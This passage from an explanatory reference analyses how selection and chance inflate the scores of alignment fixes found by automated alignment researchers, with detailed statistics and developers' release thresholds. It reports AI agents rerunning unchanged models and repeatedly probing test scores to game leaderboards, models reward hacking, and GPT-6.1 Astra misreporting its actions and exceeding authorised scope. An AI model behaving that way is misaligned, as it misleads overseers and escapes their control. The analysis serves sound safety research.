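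One reason is that headroom differs between models. If the untrained model passes 75% of the items rather than half, each lucky item makes up twice as large a share of the headroom. But a winner with a near-perfect score, like the one for reward hacking, has few items left to gain by luck.

The geometric mean makes it hard for a useless method to score well by chance, but it can also magnify the effect of luck. Once a method has improved every benchmark a little, its score depends heavily on the weakest one. The winning sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33.3% on another. Its overall score was 26.4%, so it must have closed only about 8% on the third (calculated for this reference). If that benchmark had 200 items and the untrained model passed half of them, six more passes would have raised the overall score to about 32%, and six fewer would have lowered it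 to about 17%. A search that keeps the method with the highest geometric mean will therefore tend to pick methods that were lucky on their weakest benchmark.

Chen and colleagues mention the upward bias when they compare the AARs with 28 experienced safety researchers, whose ideas scored lower. The number of attempts alone gives the AARs an advantage, since they produced 163 methods for deception and the humans produced six ideas. If all of these had been equally good, with independent errors of the size assumed above, the measured gain would have been about 5 points too high for the top-scoring human idea and about 10 points too high for the top-scoring AAR method. Chen and colleagues also trained each human idea with three random seeds, while the write-up of the winning deception method lists only one. They don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans couldn't improve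 their ideas after seeing a score.

Measuring the shortfall directly would require scoring the winners on new items from the search benchmarks. The held-out benchmarks come from other domains or scenarios, so a lower score there could come from either luck or a transfer gap. Training each winning method several times with different seeds would also help, because the table above doesn't account for luck in training. Chen and colleagues have released their code and benchmarks, so other researchers could do both.

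Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the AARs closed 85% of the deception headroom on average across several runs, compared with 82% in the run described here. This is good evidence that such searches regularly reach scores in the eighties. But each run's score is the highest of many, so averaging across runs doesn't reduce the upward bias.

Results can also differ a lot between repeated searches. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the AARs' set-up on sycophancy, such as the shared forum or internet access, the best scores ranged from 17.1 to 29.4%. They treat these differences as only suggestive, because repeating a search under the same conditions produced a larger spread. A developer who compared the winners of two searches could easily mistake this variation for evidence of a better research process.

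### Rerunning a method until it scores higher

Of the 39 attempts that Chen and colleagues flagged as cheating, 26 were reruns of an unchanged model. The reruns all have the same true gain, so picking the best one selects only on noise, and any rise in the best score is part of the shortfall. In its reasoning, one AAR called replication "the rational move", which is correct if the only aim is to rank high on the leaderboard.

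The effect in this study was probably small. Only one of the 39 flagged methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None became a reported winner. In the repeated test by Xu and colleagues, an unchanged model got a different result on 7.5% of the items. If the same were true here, the best of three submissions would score about 1.3 points of headroom above the model's average (calculated for this reference, with three benchmarks and an untrained model that passes half of the items). An AI judge that grades inconsistently would increase this gap.

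A careful researcher would also rerun a method and then average the results. If the leaderboard averaged all submissions of the same model, resubmitting a model would make its score more accurate and give the AAR no unfair advantage.

Averaging identical submissions would not help with near-copies. An AAR might take the leading method, change the learning rate slightly and submit it as a new idea. If the change makes no difference, this is statistically almost the same as a rerun, but a monitor has no reason to flag it because it is ordinary research. Five AARs were extending the current leader's code, so many attempts may have been like this. The 26 flagged cases are therefore a lower limit on how often the AARs got another chance at a high score with essentially the same method.

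People can't easily find such cases by reading the logs either. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post on three case studies at Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes written in dense jargon. Readers of these logs often came away with wrong impressions.

### Gains that stay on one benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether it matters that the AARs had to improve several benchmarks at once. They had a team work on prompt injection with only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse.

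Chance can't account for a loss of this size. A single benchmark is noisier than an average of three, but under the same assumptions as before, picking the best of 150 equally good methods would overstate its gain by only about 17 points of headroom (calculated for this reference). The score fell by 83 points on one benchmark and 69 on the other. Most of the loss must be a transfer gap, which a larger test of the same kind would not have revealed, because the method did make the model better at Open Prompt Injection.

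Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on a larger scale. Three teams of eight AARs each tried to improve the same model, Phi-4-mini, but each team got scores from a different benchmark. Together they trained and scored 453 methods. The median AAR's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not used. For each team, scores rose on one benchmark and fell on two, and the average change from the untrained model was within 3 percentage points of zero.

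The teams could also raise their scores by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. On HarmBench, the methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the headroom, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst cases, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Without the check, the search would probably have chosen a method that failed it.

In the main jailbreak search, by contrast, the AARs had to improve scores on tests from both HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the top method also improved the model's score on StrongREJECT. This suggests that requiring gains on several benchmarks removes much of the transfer gap. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible, since it is hard to predict which ones will lead to methods that generalise.

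### The top of the leaderboard against the middle

A higher score may not mean a safer model, even with several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues ran 100 Petri audits on each of eight methods, four from the deception search and four from the prompt-injection search. The methods came from different places on the leaderboard, and all had passed the capability check and had a positive score. The table gives the average audit scores, where lower is safer.

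| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method from the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained with a method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained with a method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained with the winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, the winner achieved a 6.6-point improvement and the method near the middle achieved 6.2 points. For deception, the winner did no better than the method near the middle. Calculations for this reference from the published intervals put the winner between 1.1 points worse and 0.7 points better than that method. Even a 0.7-point advantage would be small compared with the 2.1-point difference between that method and the untrained model.

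The lowest-ranked method, the one for deception, scored slightly above zero in the search but made the model significantly worse in the audits. A developer who adopted every method with a positive search score would have adopted this one.

Chen and colleagues leave open whether the benefit levels off or keeps growing too slowly to detect, because four methods per failure are too few to tell. They offer three possible explanations for the apparent levelling off. The search benchmarks may be able to produce only limited general improvement. The small models, with half an hour of training, may already be close to the safest behaviour they can reach. Or the benefit may rise with the logarithm of the score, so steady progress looks flat on an ordinary scale.

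Luck could also contribute, since the winner's score is more likely to be inflated than that of a method in the middle. But luck is unlikely to be the main cause if the winner leads by more than a few points. Across the ten searches, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. For a typical winner, the rest of the search added about 12 points of headroom. If all candidates were equally good, luck would add about 2 points between attempts 40 and 160 (calculated for this reference). The other 10 points would be true gains on the search benchmarks, though the audits don't show how much of such late gains carries over to other tests.

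The audits also ranked two pairs of winners differently from the search scores. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy and power-seeking searches but let AARs train only methods that an AI judge considered novel. On sycophancy, the new winner had a higher search score than the original, 34% against 23%, but it did worse in the audits and was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the two winners tied at 41%, but the new one was much safer in the audits. These are only two pairs, but such errors matter because they change which fix a developer adopts.

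#### When the audit becomes the score

Petri is an independent test only as long as nobody selects on it. In three further searches, Chen and colleagues used Petri audits as the score, covering ten kinds of failure at once. In one search, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions, and the best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Because the best solution was chosen using the same audit that produced the 65% figure, the true difference from the released model is probably somewhat larger than 7 points.

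The other two searches, on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, also show that a method can pass a side-effect check by luck. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 on a combined safety score but failed the check for excessive refusal. The best submission that passed reached 21.6. Its refusal rating was still slightly worse than the untrained model's (1.047 against 1.011 on a scale from 1 to 10), and it passed only because the lower end of its confidence interval just met the limit. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the winner passed by 0.001.

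These amounts of extra refusal are tiny and would hardly matter in practice, but the same thing can happen with a side effect that does matter. When methods with larger side effects also tend to score higher, choosing the highest-scoring method that passes the check will favour methods that passed by luck.

### From a chat benchmark to a production model

The earlier study, from April 2026, concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker, less accurate one, much as humans might one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct labels.

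In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AARs work on a dataset of chat preferences, where the task is to tell which of two answers is better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The AARs recovered 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work.

The AARs never saw the correct labels for the test data, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score each time. The test data therefore guided the search, and the 0.97, like the 82% for deception, is a search score. A limit on submissions would have been hard to set. Wen and colleagues found that only very strict limits, about ten submissions in hundreds of hours, suppressed the gaming they observed. With any more practical limit, the AARs planned their submissions more carefully and still gamed the score.

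The researchers then applied two of the methods to new datasets, on which the model had to judge solutions to maths and coding problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. Another leading method recovered 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code.

Comparing the maths and code results gives a rough idea of how much of each drop was due to selection. The search used neither dataset, so any luck in the best method's chat score should be missing from both. The method lost only 0.03 on maths, so luck can explain little of the 0.50 it lost on code, unless maths suited the method better than chat and hid a larger loss from luck. The researchers also adjusted the methods' settings for the new datasets, so the 0.94 on maths and the 0.47 on code may be slightly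 too high.

Wen and colleagues think the method that failed on code did so because it relied heavily on the strong model's own predictions before training, which were much worse on code than on maths. Because this failure came from a change of setting, testing on new chat items would not have exposed it.

The last test was on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure and data on which chat answers people find helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the AARs' "most effective" one. According to the technical write-up, it was a method that estimates how reliable each weak label is and corrects the labels accordingly, and it scored 0.78 in the search. If the write-up is right, the test did not use the method that scored 0.97.

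Selection's contribution is harder to estimate here, because the production result is on a different scale and the trial changed the model, the data and the training system together. Wen and colleagues blame the change of setting, saying that the production model's preferences between answers, which the method needs to correct the labels, were too weak on this data. They tried only a simple way of eliciting those preferences and suspect that a better one might have worked. A result within the noise also doesn't rule out a small true gain. To separate the causes, the researchers could have scored the method on new chat items with the original small models before moving it to production. Any loss at that stage would have been mostly due to luck, and any further loss in production would have come from the new setting.

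## How large the effects of alignment interventions are

Luck inflates the winning fix's score, and how much this matters depends on the size of the fix's effect. Published effects from 2025 and 2026 range from less than one percentage point to more than 60. They tend to be large when a model misbehaves often and small when earlier training has dealt with most of the problem.

### Measured effects and their errors

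A five-point effect is solid evidence when measured on 7,500 test items but weak evidence on 40, so it helps to divide each effect by its standard error. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of a rate, so the rate's standard error is half the interval's width divided by 1.96. The standard error of a change is the square root of the sum of the two rates' squared standard errors.

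Irpan, Turner and colleagues (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, 2025) reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% (interval 65.0 to 70.6) to 2.9% (2.0 to 3.9). The standard errors of the two rates are 1.43 and 0.48 points, so the standard error of the change is 1.5 points. The drop of 64.9 points is 43 times that.

The other entries in the table come from the AAR searches and from comparisons between successive models. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The Next Web (2026) reports hallucination rates for the same two models. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives reward hacking rates for that model and for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is the document in which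 a developer reports a model's test results.)

For this reference, we calculated the multiples and the intervals for the changes, and inferred the number of sycophancy items from the published intervals. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Behaviour and model | Source | Before → after | Test items | 95% interval of the change | Change ÷ standard error | Candidates tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
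| Successful jailbreaks on ClearHarm, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Irpan and colleagues | 67.8% → 2.9% | 1,068 | 62 to 68 points | 43 | Learning-rate sweep |
| Successful jailbreaks on WildguardTest, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Irpan and colleagues | 47.2% → 8.4% | 2,040 | 36 to 41 points | 31 | Learning-rate sweep |
| Sycophancy, Gemma 2 2B | Irpan and colleagues | 51.1% → 38.3% | about 7,500 | 11 to 14 points | 16 | Learning-rate sweep |
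| Sycophancy, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Irpan and colleagues | 14.0% → 10.8% | about 7,500 | 2 to 4 points | 6 | Learning-rate sweep |
| Ten failures, AAR winners on small open models | Chen and colleagues | 0% → 26 to 96% of headroom closed | 3 to 5 benchmarks of about 200 | ±7 points (deception), ±14 (sycophancy) | 22 (deception), 4 (sycophancy) | 44 to 221 |
| Deception audit score, mid-ranked method against winner | Chen and colleagues | 5.4 → 5.7 (lower is safer) | 100 conversations each | 0.7 better to 1.1 worse | 0.5, in the wrong direction | 163 |
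| Ten failures, AAR's fix for early Opus 4.8 against released Opus 4.8 | Chen and colleagues | 65% → 72% of headroom closed | – | – | – | Over 50 for the AAR's fix |
| Exceeding authorised scope, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 48% → 0% | – | – | – | – |
| Hallucination, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | The Next Web | 12.2% → 4.2% | – | – | – | – |
| Reward hacking on impossible coding problems, Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | *Section 4a* | 45.0% → 37.5% | – | – | – | – |
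| The same, with a prompt against hacking | *Section 4a* | 37.5% → 20.0% | – | – | – | – |

The errors for the AAR winners depend on the same assumptions as the earlier estimates of luck in their scores. The error for sycophancy is larger because that winner has one weak benchmark.

These standard errors account only for chance in which items are in the test. Irpan and colleagues got their intervals by resampling test items, so the intervals leave out differences between training runs. Items can also be less independent than their number suggests. The ClearHarm items are harmful requests with jailbreaks applied. If there were 178 requests with six jailbreaks each, and all six versions of a request always succeeded or failed together, the standard error would be 2.4 times as large. The drop would still be about 18 standard errors, so this hardly matters for the largest effects, but it could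 matter a great deal for an effect of three or four standard errors.

### First fixes and late refinements

Irpan and colleagues found that the same methods can perform very differently as a first fix, when the failure is still common in the model, than as a late refinement, when earlier training has mostly removed it.

Consistency training teaches a model to stick to its own answer to a plain prompt when the prompt also contains a jailbreak or a user's wrong opinion. Researchers compared it with three alternatives: matching the model's internal activations instead of its answers, preference optimisation, and ordinary fine-tuning on answers from an older model. All four methods reduced sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B, by 13 to 23 percentage points. Beforehand, the model had gone along with the user's wrong suggestion about half the time.

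Gemini 2.5 Flash went along with the user only 14% of the time. Consistency training reduced this by 3.2 points. Matching activations reduced it by 0.7 points, or 1.3 standard errors (calculated for this reference). The other two methods made the model more sycophantic. Preference optimisation worked best on the small model, with a 23-point improvement, but made sycophancy 13 points worse on Flash, so a developer who chose a fix based on the small model's results would have adopted a harmful one.

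Late refinements have small effects partly because few failures are left to fix. At a failure rate of 14%, no method can gain more than 14 percentage points. The noise shrinks much less, since the standard error at 14% is still about 70% of what it is at 50% on a test of the same size. Late effects are therefore smaller relative to their standard error, even when the method works well.

Whether a fix is a first fix depends on the failure as much as on the model. Flash had little sycophancy left, but more than two thirds of the ClearHarm jailbreaks still succeeded against it, which left room for the 65-point drop. The fix that produced this drop also reduced the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that Flash answered, from 98.1% to 73.1% on one test and from 89.5% to 77.9% on another. These tests had only 105 and 86 items, so the second fall, though nearly 12 points, is just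 2.1 standard errors (calculated for this reference). Irpan and colleagues attribute part of the lost helpfulness to the criterion they used to choose among training runs, since some other settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

#### The early Opus 4.8 checkpoint

The AAR search on Claude Opus 4.8 started from an early checkpoint that had received some supervised training with alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training. The AAR's fix, a training set of about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the headroom, compared with 72% for the released model. The effect of applying a good fix rather than no further treatment was therefore 65 percentage points of headroom, much larger than the seven-point difference between the two good treatments.

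The seven points are the difference between two alternative models developed from the early checkpoint, so they don't measure the effect of adding production training to the AAR's fix. They also cover only the ten failures in the audit. The AAR optimised for exactly those ten, while production training has many other aims.

A seven-point difference is small enough for selection to matter. The AAR's fix was the best of more than 50, and if 50 candidates are equally good, the winner's score is too high by about 2.25 standard errors on average. With a candidate-specific standard error of three points of headroom, selection would inflate the winner's score by nearly seven points, and the true difference from the released model would be about 14 points (calculated for this reference). The candidates probably differed in quality, which would make the overstatement smaller. Selection could affect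 a ranking of the two treatments, but it doesn't call the first 65 points into question.

In Chen and colleagues' week-long searches on larger open models, late gains could still be substantial. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best score was 17.1 after one day and 21.6 by the last day. On the 72-billion-parameter model, it rose from 20.2 after one day to 38.7 on the third, and the next 112 submissions failed to improve it. Searches evidently differ in how quickly they move from first fixes to refinements, and a developer can't infer this from the number of attempts.

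#### Changes between successive models

A new model differs from its predecessor in many ways at once, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of a single intervention. They do show how large the changes are likely to be when a developer is deciding on a release.

Many alignment interventions have effects close to zero. Anthropic describes the overall rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 as comparable to that in Opus 4.5, with some increases. In multi-turn safety tests, Anthropic found that Opus 5 performed similarly to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline responses on election integrity. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most alignment measures but was slightly worse in a few, such as how easily a harmful system prompt can influence it.

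The reward hacking rates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview aren't enough to establish whether the declines are real, because that depends on the number of trials. All four rates on the coding problems are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each came from 40 trials. In that case, the fall from 45.0% to 37.5% is only 0.7 standard errors, and the fall from 37.5% to 20.0% is 1.8 (calculated for this reference). With many more trials, both declines could be statistically reliable.

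At the other extreme, the rate of misbehaviour in a test that OpenAI built in response to an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face fell from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Even with just 50 trials per model, this difference would be almost seven standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to rule out that the model learned to behave well in those particular circumstances without becoming more careful elsewhere. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, did not find it encouraging that specific misbehaviours had gone from a high rate to about zero. However, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take misaligned or destructive actions in realistic browsing and professional computer environments.

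### Why rare behaviours are harder

When a behaviour is rare, most test items provide almost no information about it, because both the old model and the new one pass them. Suppose a fix reduces a failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. On a 200-item test, the old model will fail about two items and the new one about one. In roughly four comparisons out of ten, the new model will fail at least as many items as the old one.

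To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs approximately this many independent trials of each model:

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The figures below, calculated for this reference, show what is needed to detect that a fix has halved a failure rate.

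| Failure rate before → after | Trials needed for each model |
|---|---|
| 50% → 25% | 55 |
| 10% → 5% | 430 |
| 1% → 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% → 0.05% | 47,000 |

When a developer tests a single candidate chosen in advance against a rare failure, the number of trials needed is about 47 divided by the starting failure rate. A behaviour that is ten times rarer therefore needs ten times as many trials.

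Selection makes it even harder to tell whether a fix has reduced a rare behaviour. If 150 candidates all leave the failure rate at 1%, each has a 13% chance of showing no failures on a 200-item test. If the results are independent, about 20 of the 150 would get a perfect score and appear to work despite having no effect. Even without selection, a candidate with no failures in 200 trials could plausibly have a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

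Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out benchmarks on which the untrained model already scored above 90%. That was sensible for their purposes, but their results therefore provide little evidence about rare failures. They suggest future work on better methods for estimating very low probabilities, because an AAR cannot optimise against a failure that hardly ever appears in its tests.

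A low measured rate doesn't prove that a behaviour is rare in use. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated situations. When they tried a proposed remedy, mixing the bad training data with harmless data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard test questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt resemble the insecure code data. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 25% for GPT-4o and 43% for GPT-4.1.

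The researchers drew 100 answers per question and trained at least three models for each mixture, so the low rates on the standard questions are unlikely to be due to chance. But the standard test had only eight questions, and drawing another thousand answers to each would have made the 0.4% estimate more precise without revealing the 25% rate.

### Selection and replication in the published figures

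The effects in the table are biased upwards overall, because researchers and developers usually chose these results from many attempts. The AAR winners are the clearest case. Less obviously, the starting models in those searches were also selected, because Chen and colleagues took the usable model with the most room to improve for each failure. A model is more likely to be picked if it was unlucky on the benchmarks, and its measured gain will then include some recovery from that bad luck. If the untrained model's true pass rate was 52% but it scored 50%, a method that changes nothing would appear to close 4% of the headroom on new items (calculated for this reference).

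Irpan and colleagues reported the best run from a sweep of learning rates for each method. For jailbreaks, they chose it on two benchmarks that they did not use for the final scores, so that choice should not have inflated the scores. For sycophancy, the large test limits how much luck could add. If they had picked the best of ten equally good runs on the same questions used for the final scores, luck would have added only about half a point to the 3.2-point improvement on Flash (calculated for this reference). They also tried another training method, negative preference optimisation, but left it out of the results after failing to get it to work, so the methods in the main tables are better on average than the full set they tried.

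Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, were unusually open about how many variants they tried. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model doesn't learn to do it unasked. The developer leaves this instruction out when the model is in use. For reward hacking on coding tasks, Wichers and colleagues tried four such instructions on Qwen 2 7B and trained at least five models with each. All four beat a baseline that only added a safety instruction at test time. When every training example contained a hack, two of the four also did better than the model before training.

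Wording can matter a lot. For sycophancy, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. A developer who published only the best wording would make the method look better than it is. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that produces the bad behaviour most strongly before training. In four of the five cases they examined, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. This approach also avoids most of the selection shortfall, because the developer doesn't choose the instruction by its safety score after training.

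Inoculation prompting has the best replication record of the interventions discussed here. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested it on models that learned to reward hack and found that it reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never learned to hack. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that it works on standard questions in three datasets. They also found a reason to be cautious about it, because misalignment returned when the prompt resembled the inoculation instruction, even if it said the opposite.

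*Shallow Beliefs* also tested training on synthetic documents as an alternative. This convinced a model, by several measures, that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned, but it did not prevent the wider misalignment. A developer who scored candidates by the model's stated beliefs would have picked a fix that didn't work.

Of the effects in the table, those of consistency training have the most support. Irpan and colleagues, who did not invent the method, found that it reduced both sycophancy and jailbreaks in all five models they tried. The AARs' winning method for deception and the best human idea for the same failure also rely on training a model towards its own honest answers. This is encouraging for the general approach but doesn't confirm any particular number. Chen and colleagues themselves repeated the AAR winners' gains on larger models. OpenAI and Anthropic measured the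 figures for their successive models themselves, and each figure describes one released model rather than a method others could apply.

### Which effects luck could imitate

Even the best of 10,000 equally good candidates would look only about 3.9 standard errors better than it is. Luck in any realistic search therefore could not produce the ClearHarm result, at 43 standard errors, or the sycophancy result on Gemma, at 16. On a 200-item test, choosing the best of 150 candidates overstates its score by about 3 to 8 points, so luck could exaggerate the effect of a first fix worth tens of points but could not account for all of it.

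The AARs' sycophancy winner, at about four standard errors, looks more vulnerable to luck, but luck is unlikely to have supplied most of its 26% of headroom. Chen and colleagues also ran searches for the same failure that allowed only plain supervised fine-tuning. Each tried at least 150 methods, and the best scores were 4.5% and 6.0% of headroom, including any gain from luck. The transfer gap could still be large, since it can be as big as the effect itself.

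Luck could more easily explain the gains from late refinements. Flash's 3.2-point improvement in sycophancy was convincing because the test had thousands of items. On a 200-item test, the best of four useless candidates would, on average, appear to improve by as much if the scores were as noisy as the upper end of Hu and Tang's range. At the lower end, it would take about 130 candidates (calculated for this reference). Both are ordinary numbers of attempts. Luck could also produce a difference like the seven points between two good treatments in the Opus 4.8 comparison, or make an already rare behaviour seem to disappear.

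Noise of this size can also hide harm. In Chen and colleagues' ten searches, every winning method lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of whether it follows precise instructions. In five of the searches the loss was between 9.5 and 12 points, but Chen and colleagues accepted the methods because each drop was within its confidence interval on 200 items. Losses in all ten searches are hard to attribute to chance, even though some of the searches used the same untrained model. A developer who adopts a refinement for a three-point safety gain could be accepting a side effect three times as large that no single test detects.

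## What margins deployment decisions and safety cases leave

Overstating a result by a few points changes a decision only if the result was within a few points of the threshold. AI developers rarely publish a numerical threshold for alignment. Their policies mostly describe acceptable risk in words and name the people who decide whether a model meets the description, so outsiders usually can't calculate the margin.

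### Bars stated in words

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports. Version 3.0 introduced both. According to GovAI's guide to that version, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the reports appear every three to six months and the goals are "no hard commitments". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle.

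Anthropic also states its conclusions about individual models in words. It rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already judged very low, and reports no new concerning alignment properties. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates its alignment risk "very low", although higher than that of previous Sonnet models.

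A sufficiently bad result would change a rating like this, but there is no way to tell how many points on a deception benchmark that would take. Comparing each model with the last one also lets small increases in risk add up, since five successive models could each be slightly riskier than the one before without any single comparison causing concern. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises the card for basing some reassuring conclusions on comparisons or evaluations that the card's own findings put in doubt, but stresses that this doesn't show the model to be unsafe.

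OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities have a similar form. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may deploy a model with "High" capability only after it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. Capability levels depend on what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards only as research categories, for which the company was still developing evaluations. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

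OpenAI's newer rules for reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, address alignment more directly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines recommend "blocking thresholds" for models that recognise when they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, but the published accounts give no values for these thresholds. The guidelines cover RL training, not deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and any of them should be able to veto the run.

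The clearest numbers in OpenAI's recent rules are for response times. Staff should pause suspicious activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). At the time, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned RL run until it had "more evidence of alignment", but it didn't define how much more. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, OpenAI likewise asks whether a model's combined protections are "sufficient" for its capabilities and access.

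Later that month, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how capable models may become before safeguards catch up. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help set common benchmarks. This could eventually produce a numerical threshold for capability and monitoring, but not for the effect of an alignment fix.

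In Google DeepMind's framework, reaching an "alert threshold" starts a review. Bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council then have to approve a response plan, according to the text quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025).

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) come closer to asking for a number. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they want alignment research to produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that a new model is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. The estimate has to be calibrated, so about one in a hundred models assigned a 1% risk should actually be scheming. The estimated risk also has to be low, but they don't say how low. *Safety cases for frontier AI* similarly defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk.

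None of the rules quoted here includes a confidence level or a buffer for measurement error. Developers may use stricter numerical criteria internally, and a verbal standard can be demanding in practice. But if nobody has written down the threshold before seeing the scores, a selected score can influence where people think it should be.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026, alignment tests changed a release decision. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had taken, and more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

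Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. Training that rewards a model for pushing through obstacles could plausibly produce both changes, though OpenAI still had to investigate the cause.

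The public accounts don't include the scores, the threshold or the number of tests. "Didn't quite" suggests a near miss, but it isn't enough to estimate a margin. The accounts also leave out whether OpenAI had compared several versions of the model, so it's unclear whether selection played any part. The case does show that a developer can act on an alignment regression without publishing a numerical rule.

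A developer that set its bar on AISI's test of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, would have reached a very different view of the model from a developer that used OpenAI's own test. In AISI's simulations, run without OpenAI's standard safeguards, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. On OpenAI's test of exceeding authorised scope, Astra had done better than Sol, with a rate of 0% compared with 48%. The tests differ in many ways, and AISI noted that awareness of the simulation could have affected its results.

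According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI intends to keep the base model behind GPT-6.1 and train it further, rewarding correct behaviour. Each new training run would then be a candidate fix. If OpenAI tried many runs and kept the first one to pass the old tests, a model whose true score was just below the passing mark would need only a little luck to pass.

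### A capability gate that lets ten-point losses through

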